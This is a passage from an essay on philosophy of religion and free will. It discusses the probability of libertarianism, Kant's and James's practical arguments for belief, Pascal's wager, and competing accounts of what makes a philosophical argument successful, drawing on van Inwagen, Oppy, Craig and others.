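Libertarianism combines incompatibilism with the claim that we have free will, so it cannot be more probable than either of them. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in each must have a credence of at least 0.6 in libertarianism. Libertarianism is false if either part is false, whereas the conclusion of the kalam argument could be true even if one of its premises were false.

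The two parts of libertarianism, incompatibilism and the claim that we are free, may also make each other less likely. Suppose a man gives incompatibilism a probability of 0.5. If it is false, he is sure that we are free, because freedom then requires only the ordinary abilities that everyone can see we have. If it is true, freedom also requires undetermined choices, and he gives us only a 0.4 chance of being free. His credence in free will is then 0.7, but his credence in libertarianism is only 0.2.

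The fact that we deliberate and act for reasons does not favour libertarianism over its rivals. Andrew notes that compatibilists such as Daniel Dennett, libertarians such as Robert Kane and sceptics such as Derk Pereboom all accept it. Each of their theories leads us to expect it, so it barely changes the odds between them. The feeling that a choice is open also seems to be weak evidence for libertarianism, if people would have that feeling whether or not determinism was true.

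Proof of determinism would refute libertarianism but not compatibilism, so libertarians take a risk that compatibilists do not. If physicists instead showed that some events are undetermined, as many interpretations of quantum mechanics imply, that would count against hard determinism. But it would not be enough to establish libertarianism, which requires undetermined events to occur in people's choices and under their control. The random decay of an atom in a distant star, for example, would not meet this requirement.

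The risk depends on the version of libertarianism. O'Connor and others think that the person herself causes her choice, which requires a new kind of cause. Pereboom objects that if physical laws fix the probability of each bodily movement, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the choices of independent agents to keep matching those probabilities. Agent-causal libertarians can answer that people's choices sometimes depart from what physics would predict, but nobody has observed this. Kane needs no new kind of cause, because he thinks a person's reasons and efforts cause her choice without determining it. But if two people could have exactly the same reasons, make exactly the same effort, and still choose differently, the difference between them looks like luck.

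Compatibilism is simpler than libertarianism because it requires no special causes and no particular kind of physics, but it is false if the Consequence Argument is sound. A libertarian can reasonably say that she accepts the extra commitments because she finds van Inwagen's premises, taken together, more probable than not, and cannot believe that nobody is ever free. Van Inwagen admits that he does not understand how an undetermined choice could be up to us. He calls free will a mystery but believes in it because he finds the alternatives even harder to believe.

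The probability of libertarianism can also affect the probability of God. Many theists say that God allows evil because he wanted to create people who choose freely, and that even God could not determine such choices. This explanation requires libertarian free will. Suppose that the evil we find would be ten times likelier on atheism than on theism if there were no libertarian free will, but only twice as likely if there were. For a theist who gives libertarianism a probability of 0.3, evil is then about four and a half times likelier on atheism, rather than ten. In the earlier example, that would leave the woman with a credence in God of 0.38 instead of 0.22. She would still have to explain how anyone's free choice accounts for the suffering of animals that lived millions of years before there were people.

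## Belief on practical grounds

The woman with a credence of 0.38 in God may never find better evidence, but she still has to decide whether to pray and what to teach her children. Some philosophers think a belief can be reasonable because of what acting or living well requires, even if nobody can show that it is true. Immanuel Kant argued this way for belief in both God and free will.

### Why theory cannot decide

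Immanuel Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), sets out an "antinomy" about freedom, a pair of arguments that look equally good but have contradictory conclusions. Freedom here means the power to start a series of events without any earlier event determining one to do so. Each argument is an attempt to derive an absurdity from the other's conclusion.

- **For freedom.** Suppose that everything happens by laws of nature. Then every event has a cause, which is itself an earlier event with a cause of its own. The series never reaches a beginning, so the causes of an event are never complete. But the laws themselves require a sufficient cause for everything that happens. So some cause must start a series by itself.
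- **Against freedom.** Suppose that there is such a cause. Then nothing in its earlier state determines it to start acting. That breaks the law that every event follows from what came before, and without this law our experience would not hang together. So there is no such cause.

A determinist could resist the first argument by saying that each event is fully explained by the one before it, even if the series has no beginning. Kant thinks both sides confuse things as they appear to us with things as they are in themselves, and that the law of cause and effect applies only to appearances. All the actions we observe could then follow from earlier events while the person, as she is in herself, is free. We cannot know that she is free, because we have no experience of things in themselves. But we can think of her as free without contradiction, which Kant says is all that morality needs from theory.

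On Kant's view, everything a person visibly does has natural causes, so it is hard to see what difference her hidden freedom makes. Most libertarians today look for undetermined choices in the ordinary world instead. But one can reject Kant's solution and still agree that theory has not settled whether people have free will.

### Opinion, belief and knowledge

Kant distinguishes three ways of holding something to be true: opinion, belief and knowledge. Someone with an opinion is aware that her grounds are not enough to convince even herself. A believer has grounds that are enough for her, and her belief can be very firm, but she recognises that they do not establish the claim for everyone. Someone with knowledge has grounds that are sufficient for everyone.

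Some beliefs guide action when there is no time to find out more. In Kant's example, a doctor has to treat a patient in danger without knowing what is wrong with him. The doctor judges from the symptoms that it is tuberculosis and acts on that, although he admits that another doctor might judge better. Kant suggests using a bet to test how firm such a belief is. A man who talks as if he could not be wrong may be willing to risk one ducat but not ten.

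Other beliefs concern things we can do nothing about. Kant would have bet everything he had that there is life on at least one of the planets we can see. He puts belief in a wise creator in the same group when it rests on the order in nature, and says we often lose hold of such beliefs when we meet objections.

Kant thinks moral belief in God is more stable, because it depends on a commitment he cannot give up without despising himself. Even so, he will not say "It is morally certain that there is a God", only "I am morally certain". He holds that nobody can claim to know that God exists. If anyone did know, Kant would hope to learn from them, because knowledge of that kind can be taught.

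### From duty to God and freedom

Kant's moral argument for God, which he developed further in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), is roughly this:

1. We have a duty to do all we can to bring about the highest good, in which people are happy in proportion to their virtue.
2. We can have a duty to pursue something only if it is possible.
3. Nature does not match happiness to virtue, and we cannot make it do so.
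4. So we must assume that there is a God who can, and a future life in which he does.

Kant calls such assumptions "postulates". His contemporary Thomas Wizenmann objected that needing a thing does not make it real, giving the example of a man in love with a perfect beauty he may only have imagined. Kant agreed about the lover but replied that duties differ from wishes, because we can want the impossible but cannot be obliged to do it.

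That answers Wizenmann, but the argument has other weaknesses. A doctor can have a duty to fight disease without believing that anyone will ever abolish it, so we might have a duty to promote the highest good even if nobody can fully achieve it. And to aim at something sensibly, we need only think it may be possible. Thinking that there may be a God seems enough for that.

The argument for freedom is more direct. Kant imagines a ruler who threatens to execute a man at once unless he gives false testimony. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but Kant thinks he will admit without hesitation that he could, because he knows that he ought to refuse and nobody is obliged to do what he cannot do.

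In 1781 Kant said that we could leave the deeper question of freedom aside when deciding what to do. By 1788 he called freedom the "keystone" of his system and said that the ideas of God and immortality get their support from it. Stern explains in *Round Kant or Through Him?* why freedom has a different standing from God. We assume God's existence to make sense of a goal that morality sets us, and something weaker than belief, such as hope, might be enough for that. But if we were not free, we would have no moral obligations.

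The argument about the threatened man validly concludes that he can refuse, from the premises that he ought to refuse and that "ought" implies "can". Stern therefore thinks Kant is offering evidence for freedom, though it comes from our awareness of duty and not from observation. A sceptic could reverse the argument and conclude that, since nobody is free, nobody has any duties. Kant would have to accept this if theory could prove that we are not free, which is why he needs his solution to the antinomy.

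Compatibilists can accept the argument as it stands, so a libertarian still needs a separate argument for incompatibilism.

### The right to believe

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), relies on our hopes and needs where Kant relied on duty. He is concerned with choices between two beliefs, which he calls options, and he counts an option as "genuine" if it meets three conditions:

- **Live.** Both beliefs have some appeal to the person choosing. James assumed that his audience felt some pull towards both Christianity and agnosticism, but none towards theosophy or Islam.
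- **Forced.** There is no way to avoid choosing. A man told to go out with his umbrella or without it can stay at home, but a man told to accept a truth or go without it has no third course.
- **Momentous.** The opportunity is unique, the stakes are high, or the choice is hard to reverse. An invitation to join a North Pole expedition is momentous. A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis that comes to nothing has lost only a year.

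James holds that when evidence cannot settle a genuine option, our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and desires) may and must settle it. In his view, someone who suspends judgment has also let a passion decide, because she fears error more than she hopes for truth. James compares Clifford, who forbids belief without sufficient evidence, to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever so that nobody gets hurt.

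James does not extend this freedom to every question. Most people can manage without a theory of X-rays, so they should wait for the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* adds that he does not permit belief against the balance of the evidence. His argument therefore does not justify belief for the brother who ended up thinking God very unlikely, and even the sister's 0.38 may be too low for it to apply.

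James takes religion to claim that the best things are eternal and that we are better off even now if we believe this. If religion is true, a person who waits for proof loses this benefit just as surely as one who disbelieves. James compares this person to a man who never proposes to a woman because he is not certain she will turn out to be an angel.

James also points out that a belief can help to make itself true. A man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will be friendlier, and so more likeable. A few robbers can rob a train full of passengers because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers trusted one another to rise together, nobody would try to rob them. James suggests that a personal God might reveal himself only to people who meet him half-way, although belief cannot bring God into existence.

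James concludes that a rule is irrational if it would prevent us from recognising certain truths even if they were there. Allen Wood replied that any rule restricting belief might do that, including James's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that James meant specifically truths for which the evidence comes only after one believes. There may be such truths, but James's examples do not quite show it. The suitor can propose without believing that the woman is an angel, and a passenger can stand up while only hoping that the others will follow. Perhaps an agnostic could meet God halfway by praying, without believing first.

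### The first act of free will

James had faced such a choice himself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James (1842—1910)*, by the end of 1869 his scientific training was making it impossible for him to believe in human freedom or in the value of struggling for moral ideals, and he was becoming depressed. In April 1870, after reading the French philosopher Charles Renouvier, he wrote in his diary, "My first act of free will shall be to believe in free will." He resolved to assume, at least until the next year, that free will was not an illusion.

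James's choice between free will and determinism seems to have met the conditions he later set. He felt the pull of both views, and his health and work were at stake. The choice was also forced, because staying undecided would have meant giving up whatever good the belief might do, as he wrote in an 1876 essay that Stern quotes. He added that if determinism is true, we cannot help what we choose to believe, and if it is false, we can reach the truth only by using our freedom. The first half of this argument offers little reassurance, because a belief we cannot help having can still be wrong.

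In his lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), James argues that no observation could settle the matter. Suppose he walks home along Divinity Avenue, and then the powers that govern the universe turn back time and he takes Oxford Street instead. Someone who saw both walks could not tell which of them had been impossible. He therefore argues from regret. A man in Brockton had murdered his wife because he was bored with her. We think that this ought not to have happened, but if determinism is true, nothing else could have. James thinks a determinist has three choices:

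1. She can keep the regret and conclude that the world is one in which what ought to happen is impossible.
2. She can decide that the murder was for the best. Then our regret is a mistake, but it too had to happen, so the world still contains something that ought not to be there.
3. She can say that the murder and the regret are both good, because they deepen our understanding of good and evil. James thinks that people who really believed this would stop caring whether they did wrong.

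James finds a world with undetermined choices less irrational than any of the alternatives, though he says he has not proved that we live in one.

A hard determinist could accept the first choice, since its gloominess does not make determinism less likely. Stern offers James a better defence. We test a theory partly by how well it fits our other beliefs, including our moral judgments. If determinism would force us to give up all regret about what people do, that counts against it. James would then be offering the same general kind of evidence as van Inwagen's verdict about Alice in her prison.

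But compatibilists deny that determinism would force this on us. On their view, the murderer ought to have spared his wife, and would have done so if he had cared about her. James called such views "soft determinism" and dismissed them as a "quagmire of evasion", but that is not much of an argument. He also may not have needed libertarian free will to recover in 1870. He needed to believe that his efforts could change his life, which compatibilists also believe.

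### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God as one might argue for a bet. The expected value of a bet is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose that God exists with probability p, and that believers will then enjoy infinite happiness, while every other outcome has only finite value:

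Believing: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite value) = ∞

Not believing: a finite value

Belief is then the better bet even if p is one in a million. James requires that the evidence leave the question open, but the wager would favor belief in God even for someone with strong evidence against it. James thought that a faith adopted after such a calculation would lack "the inner soul of faith's reality", and that God might enjoy refusing these believers their reward. But he allowed that the wager could complete the faith of someone already inclined to believe.

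The same calculation favours any god who offers an infinite reward. James imagines a letter from the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, promising infinite happiness to everyone who acknowledges him. There might even be a god who rewards honest doubters. Each of these bets has infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over another. We could add a rule to bet on the most probable god, but then we would again have to weigh evidence.

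This objection is less of a problem for James, who claims only that belief is permissible and expects people with different live options to believe different things. His position fits well with permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational.

### The wrong kind of reason

The benefits of a belief seem to be the wrong kind of reason for thinking that it is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, aliens will destroy the Earth unless Clifford believes something for which he lacks good evidence. They give him pills that each produce the belief for a day. Clearly he should take them, but the threat doesn't make the belief true. A reason to think that a claim is true is therefore different from a reason to get oneself to believe it.

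The encyclopedia's article suggests that such cases refute evidentialism, because nobody is irrational overall in doing his duty. An evidentialist can reply that it is rational for Clifford to take the pill, but the belief it gives him is still irrational. This seems the better description, because if a friend asked Clifford why he thought the claim was true, he could explain how he came to believe it but could not give any reason in its favour.

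*Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* notes that many readers take James to defend beliefs for their benefits. He could answer that truth is one of the benefits he is after, since his believer risks error for the chance of being right. This separates him from someone who believes whatever is comforting. But being willing to take that risk does not make the religious hypothesis any more probable.

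Another difficulty is that people cannot simply decide what to believe. James agrees that nobody can choose to believe that Abraham Lincoln never existed, or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. Pascal advised going to mass and taking holy water until belief followed, and people probably can influence their beliefs in this indirect way.

Critics object that cultivating belief in God for its benefits involves self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a woman who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced has nothing to hide from herself. But once she believes, she may remember why, and realise that the routine she adopted for its benefits would have convinced her whether or not God existed. She would then have a defeater for her belief, and would need to have found independent support for it along the way, perhaps in an experience of God.

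### Acting on a claim without believing it

These problems are less serious if the person only accepts the claim. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. We can do this at will. A gambler who has seen seven heads in a row may feel sure that the next toss will be tails and still refuse to bet on it. Kant's doctor can treat his patient for tuberculosis even if he thinks it is only the most likely of several possible diseases.

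An agnostic could similarly accept that God exists, and pray and give to charity on that assumption. The philosopher Anthony Kenny compared an agnostic's prayer to a cry for help from a man adrift at sea who doesn't know whether anyone can hear. John Stuart Mill thought that the evidence did not justify belief in life after death, but that people could reasonably hope for it if the hope made them happier or more useful.

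The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who behave like believers tend to become believers, so someone who thinks that only hope is justified would have the awkward task of living like a theist while taking care not to become one. Acceptance may also fail to provide what James wanted from religion, which included a sense of safety and peace. A person can hardly take much comfort in God's protection if she is only assuming for practical purposes that God exists.

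Free will is easier to accept on practical grounds, since we all have to make decisions. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, interpreting Kant, imagines that you know an electronic device in your brain is controlling everything you do today. You still have to decide what to do, so you choose as if you were free, even though you believe your decision is a sham. Stern finds this more worrying than reassuring, because it would mean that whenever we act, we have to assume something we might know to be false. And since we would choose in the same way with the device in place, the need to choose is no evidence that we are free.

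A judge can assume that people are free when she plans her own day but, for Caruso's reasons, refuse to assume it when she sentences a prisoner.

Kant and James both treat the theoretical question as open, and both would have to defer to an answer if someone found one. Kant says that if theory showed freedom to be impossible, morality would have to yield, and James allows us to decide by our hopes only where the evidence does not settle the question. A defender of proof can therefore point out that James gives an undecided person at most a reason to live as if God exists, and perhaps to hope that belief will follow, but no reason to think that God does exist.

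## What counts as a successful philosophical argument

Anyone who wants a reason to think that God exists, and not only a reason to live as if he did, needs evidence and argument. Critics often call the arguments for God failures because they change so few atheists' minds, but arguments for atheism seldom change theists' minds either. We therefore need to know what an argument has to achieve before we can say that it has failed.

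### Knockdown arguments

Robert Nozick joked that philosophers may need arguments so powerful that anyone who refuses to accept the conclusion dies. David Lewis told readers who wanted knockdown arguments for his theories that they would be disappointed. He thought that philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively, and he named only Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier as possible exceptions. In 1963 Gettier gave counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Van Inwagen largely agrees with Lewis. He allows that there may be knockdown arguments for minor theses, such as Gettier's, but not for substantive ones, such as incompatibilism.

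Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, tries to work out what a knockdown argument would be. Acceptance by all the experts is one possible test, but experts might all accept a terrible argument because they share a bias, and some of them might never have heard of a good one. Van Inwagen seems to have used a similar test when he considered Church's thesis (roughly, that a simple kind of computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation). He once thought there was a conclusive argument for it, but changed his mind when he learned that an important authority doubted it.

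Ballantyne therefore defines a knockdown argument by how it would be rational to respond to it. Anyone who understood the argument, and had no reason to doubt that they did, would be irrational not to accept its conclusion. The condition about doubt is needed because someone can understand an argument and still have reason to think they don't. Suppose Claire understands a knockdown argument but has good, though misleading, reason to think she has just eaten peyote, a cactus that causes hallucinations. She may sensibly doubt that she has understood the argument, and so not accept its conclusion.

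Even then, the definition would count some weak arguments as knockdown. If Wilson hears an argument that only slightly supports its conclusion and rejects it for no reason, he is a little irrational, as anyone in his position would be, but the argument is not a knockdown one. So Ballantyne adds that rejecting a knockdown argument must be *strongly* irrational.

A knockdown argument in this sense need not be deductive. Geologists have one for the claim that the continents move, and someone who understands their evidence and still denies that the continents move is, in van Inwagen's words, "intellectually perverse". The conclusion need not be true either. Ballantyne suggests that nineteenth-century physicists had knockdown arguments for the existence of the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light but turned out not to exist.

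### Why there might be none in philosophy

Neither Lewis nor van Inwagen explains exactly why philosophy should lack knockdown arguments, so Ballantyne considers five possible reasons. One is that philosophy differs from the sciences, perhaps because it deals with very abstract concepts and relies on intuition. He replies that nobody has shown why that difference would mean there are no knockdown arguments. Another reason is the testimony of experts such as Lewis, who looked for these arguments and found none. But van Inwagen reports that most analytic philosophers believe there are some, so the testimony conflicts.

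Two other possible explanations of why philosophy lacks knockdown arguments would prove too much, because if either were true in general, geology would lack them too. The first is that it is never irrational to give up a premise of an unwelcome argument instead of accepting its conclusion. The second is a strong form of permissivism, on which believing a claim and denying it can both be rational. Permissivism is also controversial. The philosopher Roger White objects that if a person's evidence made denying a claim just as rational as believing it, they might as well toss a coin to decide which to do.

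Ballantyne's last reason for doubting that philosophy has knockdown arguments is that, if it did, we would expect philosophers to agree on some substantive theses, and they don't. He answers that they might disagree even if there were such arguments, because philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand and far fewer people have worked on them than on scientific ones. He concludes that we should suspend judgment about whether knockdown arguments would produce agreement.

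That seems too cautious for the most famous arguments. The kalam argument has two short premises, and philosophers of religion have studied it for decades. It is hard to believe that everyone who rejects it either has misunderstood it or is strongly irrational. The same is true of van Inwagen's Consequence Argument.

### Philosophy from established facts

Ballantyne also argues that if there are knockdown arguments in other subjects, there are some in philosophy. Historians have established that the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. Astronomers have established that the earth rotates, so the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno was wrong to deny that things move. Since these steps are obvious, anyone with a knockdown argument for the historical or astronomical fact also has one for a philosophical thesis.

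A sceptic could object that historians merely assume that the past is real, and that philosophers are not entitled to. Ballantyne replies that the philosophical thesis would still be as well established as anything in history, and he doesn't see why we should want more than that. He adds that van Inwagen cannot make the sceptic's objection, because van Inwagen thinks scientists discover how things really are. We should therefore either accept that philosophy has some knockdown arguments or doubt that the sciences have any.

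This is a good argument, but it gives theists and libertarians little support. No established fact about continents or pianists seems to entail that God exists, or that nobody could be free in a deterministic world. If rational belief required a knockdown argument, theists and libertarians would all be irrational, but so would atheists and compatibilists.

### Van Inwagen's debate

In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), van Inwagen proposes a more lenient test. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) explains that he doubts any argument for a substantive philosophical thesis could convert a determined opponent, however rational. So he imagines two debaters trying to convince an audience instead of each other. The audience consists of neutral "ideal agnostics" who want to know the answer.

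Hu, in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, sets out the other conditions of the debate. It takes place in a quiet, comfortable room with a blackboard. Everyone present is as intelligent, logical and honest as possible, and nobody is in a hurry, so a debater can make a long digression to explain a point. An argument succeeds if someone could use it to convince this audience of its conclusion while an equally able opponent points out its weaknesses.

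The audience shares the general beliefs of our time and culture. An argument that space is infinite might therefore have succeeded in the eighteenth century but might fail today, when people know that many physicists take a finite universe seriously. Like a knockdown argument, a successful argument can have a false conclusion.

One advantage of the test is that a debater can use premises her opponent rejects. Fischer and Tognazzini complain that philosophers often dismiss an argument for compatibilism by saying that an incompatibilist would not accept one of its premises. This reply would not help in van Inwagen's debate, because the incompatibilist has to give the audience some reason to doubt the premise. An atheist who rejects a premise of the kalam argument would have to do the same.

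Even so, van Inwagen thinks every argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails this test. We cannot hold the ideal debate, but he thinks philosophers have sometimes come reasonably close to it. He reasons that if any well-known argument could convince the ideal audience, its conclusion would probably have far more support among philosophers than any substantive thesis has now. By this reasoning, his own Consequence Argument also fails.

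Van Inwagen's main example is the argument from evil. Its simplest form has two premises: the world contains vast amounts of horrendous evil, and if there were a God, it would not. His theist replies with a story in which God has a good reason to allow so much evil, because he wants creatures with free will. The theist does not have to show that the story is true. If agnostics who hear the story say that it might well be true, given that God exists, they have not accepted the second premise, and the argument has failed.

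### Moving the listener a little

Fischer and Tognazzini like the idea of a neutral audience but find van Inwagen's reasoning puzzling. He rejects the stricter tests because no philosophical argument could pass them, and then says that no philosophical argument passes his own test. His conclusion that the argument from evil fails is also less interesting if every other philosophical argument fails too.

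On one proposal, an argument succeeds if it makes a neutral listener more inclined to accept its conclusion, even if she does not end up believing it. Suppose her credence that God exists is 0.5, and a debate about evil lowers it to 0.4. The atheist's argument has succeeded by this standard, although she is still an agnostic. Swinburne's C-inductive arguments for God are meant to succeed in the same way.

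Van Inwagen had already said that he would accept a similar test, on which an argument succeeds if it persuades neutral agnostics that God's existence is fairly improbable. Most agnostics he meets already think this, much as he thinks it improbable that there are intelligent aliens within 10,000 light years. But he thinks the argument from evil would fail this test for the same reasons as before. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the argument might still have a smaller effect. They seem to be right, since a listener can think a theist's story might be true and still think it less likely than not.

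They admit a difficulty with their proposal. If a claim is already very probable, even a poor argument could have a large effect on somebody who started out neutral about it. They suggest that the listener should perhaps start with confidence that matches the claim's objective probability. But this would not help with arguments about God, because people disagree so much about how probable his existence is to begin with.

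### Three unwelcome consequences

David Alexander, in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, argues that van Inwagen's view has consequences that are hard to accept. First, most of us had no opinion about most philosophical questions until we heard some arguments. Van Inwagen thinks ideal agnostics would listen to both sides and remain agnostic, so we would have done the same if we had been ideally rational. Since we should try to be as rational as we can, we should all have remained agnostic forever.

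The debaters also pose a problem. In one of van Inwagen's examples, two ideally rational debaters present all their arguments, and the audience remains neutral. Norma is a nominalist, who denies that there are abstract things such as numbers and properties, and Ronald is a realist, who believes in them. Alexander asks why Norma is still a nominalist. If she had only her arguments to go on, she ought to become neutral like the audience. So she must have some reason for her view that is not an argument.

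Van Inwagen could accept this, as Plantinga does for belief in God. Norma's arguments could still be part of her reason for being a nominalist. Perhaps she believes her premises simply because they seem true to her, and believes nominalism because it follows from them. The audience can see as well as she can that it follows, but the premises don't seem true to them. If that is possible, an agnostic who comes to share Norma's view of the premises need not remain agnostic either.

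Alexander's third complaint is that van Inwagen makes it too easy to defeat the argument from evil. A theist only has to cast doubt on its premises, and she may use arguments that would not themselves convince the audience. So she could present an ontological argument. Alexander says that, for all we know, such an argument is sound. If it is, God exists and the argument from evil must have a false premise, so the debate could end almost immediately.

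The theist does not need the ontological argument to persuade an agnostic that any valid argument against God's existence may have a false premise. The agnostic already accepts this, because she thinks that God may exist. If that were enough to defeat an argument, no argument could ever move an agnostic. Van Inwagen's theist therefore has to do more than show that her story is possible. She has to leave the audience with enough doubt about the premises, and van Inwagen does not say how much that is.

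### How much evidence, and for how many listeners?

One of the two main criticisms in Hanna's *Philosophical success* (2014) concerns the standard of proof. Van Inwagen often compares his audience of agnostics to the jury in a criminal trial, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna thinks the comparison is misleading, because a jury also decides whether to hold somebody criminally liable and an audience of philosophers does not. The agnostics might use a lower standard, such as whether the conclusion is substantially more likely than not, or just more likely than not. An argument could meet one of these standards and fail another.

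Hanna's other criticism is that van Inwagen expects all the ideal agnostics to react the same way. Intelligent, honest people can have different intuitions about the same premise, so an argument might convince some and not others. Hanna therefore proposes that an argument succeeds if enough of the audience would conclude that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. He defines the appropriate standard as the lowest one at which the argument could give someone knowledge of its conclusion, if the conclusion is true.

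Hanna does not say what that standard is or how many listeners are enough, but he gives two reasons not to demand too much. First, an argument could give some people knowledge without ending the disagreement about its conclusion. Second, strict standards tend to be self-defeating. For example, a philosopher who says that an argument fails unless it would convince more than 70% of her colleagues probably has no argument for that rule that would convince that many.

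Hanna applies this to the argument from evil. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 72.8% accepted or leaned toward atheism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 72.3% accepted or leaned toward theism. Theists may be more likely to choose that specialty, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that the people who know the argument best have found it unconvincing. Hanna also notes that van Inwagen's reply to the argument relies on libertarian free will, which most philosophers reject. He concludes that van Inwagen was too quick to call the argument from evil a failure.

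His criterion is more realistic than van Inwagen's, but it is hard to use. A theist and an atheist could both accept it and still disagree about whether the argument from evil succeeds, because they could disagree about the appropriate standard and about how many listeners would think the argument meets it.

### Could there be an ideal agnostic?

Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly think that van Inwagen's test wrongly rules out the best arguments, because it requires an argument to be able to convince ideal agnostics. An obviously valid argument for an important philosophical conclusion, with only a few premises that are all common knowledge, would succeed if any philosophical argument could. But ideally rational people would already know the premises and would have drawn the conclusion themselves. None of them would be agnostic about it, so the argument would have no one to convince and could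 not succeed by van Inwagen's test.

Hu defends van Inwagen by pointing out that someone can know two things without thinking of them together. Most people know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people send flowers to graves. Few have concluded that people send the reproductive organs of plants to graves. An ideal agnostic could see everything that follows from the claims she considers together, but be no better than the rest of us at bringing the right claims to mind.

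McGrath and Kelly could answer that ideal agnostics have unlimited time and patience, so they could work through every combination. Someone who knew only 1,000 facts would have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three to consider, but she would eventually finish. Hu replies that we can give the agnostics unlimited time only when the debate begins.

This makes the audience slightly less ideal, but it saves the test. The objection also matters less for God and free will than for philosophy in general, because nobody has found an argument about either whose premises are all common knowledge. The difficulty is usually that one side doubts a premise, not that nobody has combined the premises.

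### Oppy's stricter test

Oppy, in *Arguing about Gods* (2006), sets a stricter standard than van Inwagen does. He thinks that when people have argued about a claim for centuries, an argument for it succeeds only if it ought to persuade all the reasonable people who do not yet accept the claim. He examines the arguments for and against God's existence and concludes that none meets this standard.

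Oppy thinks that people on the losing side of a philosophical dispute can still be reasonable. They may have different evidence, or may have met the same evidence in a different order and forgotten much of it. They may also have started from different beliefs, and he sees no reason to think that only one starting point is reasonable. The same piece of evidence could therefore lead one perfectly rational person to believe a claim and another to deny it.

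One of his reasons for such a high standard is that a lower one might commit us to saying that there are successful arguments for conclusions we reject. That sounds odd, but perhaps only because "successful" suggests that the matter is settled. A detective who thinks the gardener did it can still admit that there is a good argument against the butler.

### Arguments that expose inconsistency

In *Prospects for Successful Proofs of Theism or Atheism*, Oppy describes in more detail how one person's argument could change another's mind. Suppose a theist offers a naturalist an argument for God. If the naturalist rejects one of the premises, it is pointless for the theist to assert it, because the naturalist already knows that theists believe it. If he has never thought about the premise, learning that it supports theism gives him a reason to be suspicious of it. The argument has force only if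 he already accepts all the premises. In that case his beliefs are inconsistent in a way he had not noticed, and he has to give something up.

The theist does not have to believe the premises herself to show him this. Bertrand Russell did something similar in 1902, when he wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that a contradiction followed from the principles on which Frege had based arithmetic.

Frege's mistake shows that even an expert can hold inconsistent beliefs about his own subject. But it took a great logician to find the mistake, whereas the usual arguments about God have only a few simple steps. Oppy thinks it is not credible that a well-informed philosopher has accepted all the premises of such an argument for years without noticing the conclusion, and that it would even be rather insulting to suggest it.

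It is easier to find contradictions in what non-experts believe. A naturalist who has not thought much about the matter might believe that everything that begins to exist has a cause and that the whole of nature began to exist. A theist might believe that good beings always eliminate as much evil as they can and that nothing is beyond God's power. Each pair of beliefs conflicts with the person's other views. But Oppy thinks each person should also know that experts on their own side avoid the conflict, and should be prepared to defer to them.

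An argument may have no force for someone who firmly rejects one of its premises, but he could still learn that the premise is true if somebody showed him new evidence for it. Oppy allows this, but he counts it as sharing evidence rather than arguing. His claim that there are no successful arguments about God is therefore weaker than it might seem, because it doesn't rule out that the evidence favours one side.

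### Craig's reply

Craig (2008), in *Arguing Successfully about God*, says Oppy has made his own task too easy. If a successful argument has to compel every reasonable person, a critic can defeat it by mentioning any alternative that a reasonable person might believe. Oppy says, for example, that even if the Red Sea had parted for Moses and the event needed a supernatural explanation, it would not be clear that God was the best one. Craig thinks many defenders of arguments for God would happily admit that their premises are not rationally compelling, but would deny that this makes their arguments failures.

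Craig adds that Oppy's test seems to defeat itself. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an argument successful, so by his own standard Oppy needs an argument that ought to persuade all reasonable people who reject his test. Craig finds no argument for the test at all. Oppy has since answered a similar objection by saying that he does not claim to derive his view from uncontroversial premises, and that most philosophy is closer to assertion than to argument in this strict sense. His reply is consistent, but a theist could say the same about her case for God.

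Craig thinks arguments succeed to different degrees and for different people. Suppose a woman believes in God because of certain premises, and her friend reasonably accepts those premises and comes to believe in God because of them. Craig asks how the woman's argument could be a failure merely because some third person would reasonably reject it. Oppy could correctly reply that the argument has not settled the question between experts, but it has still given the friend a reason to believe in God.

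### Persuading others and justifying oneself

The philosopher Bruce Reichenbach argues in *Are Cosmological Arguments Good Arguments?* (2022) that Oppy confuses how good an argument is with how persuasive it is. People also use arguments for purposes other than persuasion. Anselm, the eleventh-century monk who devised the first well-known ontological argument, presented it within a prayer. He already believed in God and wanted to understand him better. Aquinas knew that his arguments would not persuade people who rejected his premises, and he did not think less of the arguments for that reason.

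For Reichenbach, a deductive argument is good for a particular person if it meets three conditions:

1. It is sound.
2. She has good reason to believe that it is sound.
3. It adds to her knowledge. She must know the premises better than the conclusion, and she must not believe them only because she already believes the conclusion.

Oppy denies that arguments can support a belief in this way. Suppose a man believes that Paris is in France and that Elizabeth owns a Saturn. He can construct an argument: Elizabeth owns a Saturn; if she owns a Saturn, Paris is in France; therefore Paris is in France. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever both of its parts are, so he is committed to both premises. But it would be absurd for this argument to make him any surer that Paris is in France. Reichenbach's third condition explains why, since the man's only reason to accept the "if" statement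 is that he already believes Paris is in France. Someone who finds it obvious that whatever begins to exist has a cause, whether or not there is a God, accepts that premise without relying on a belief in God.

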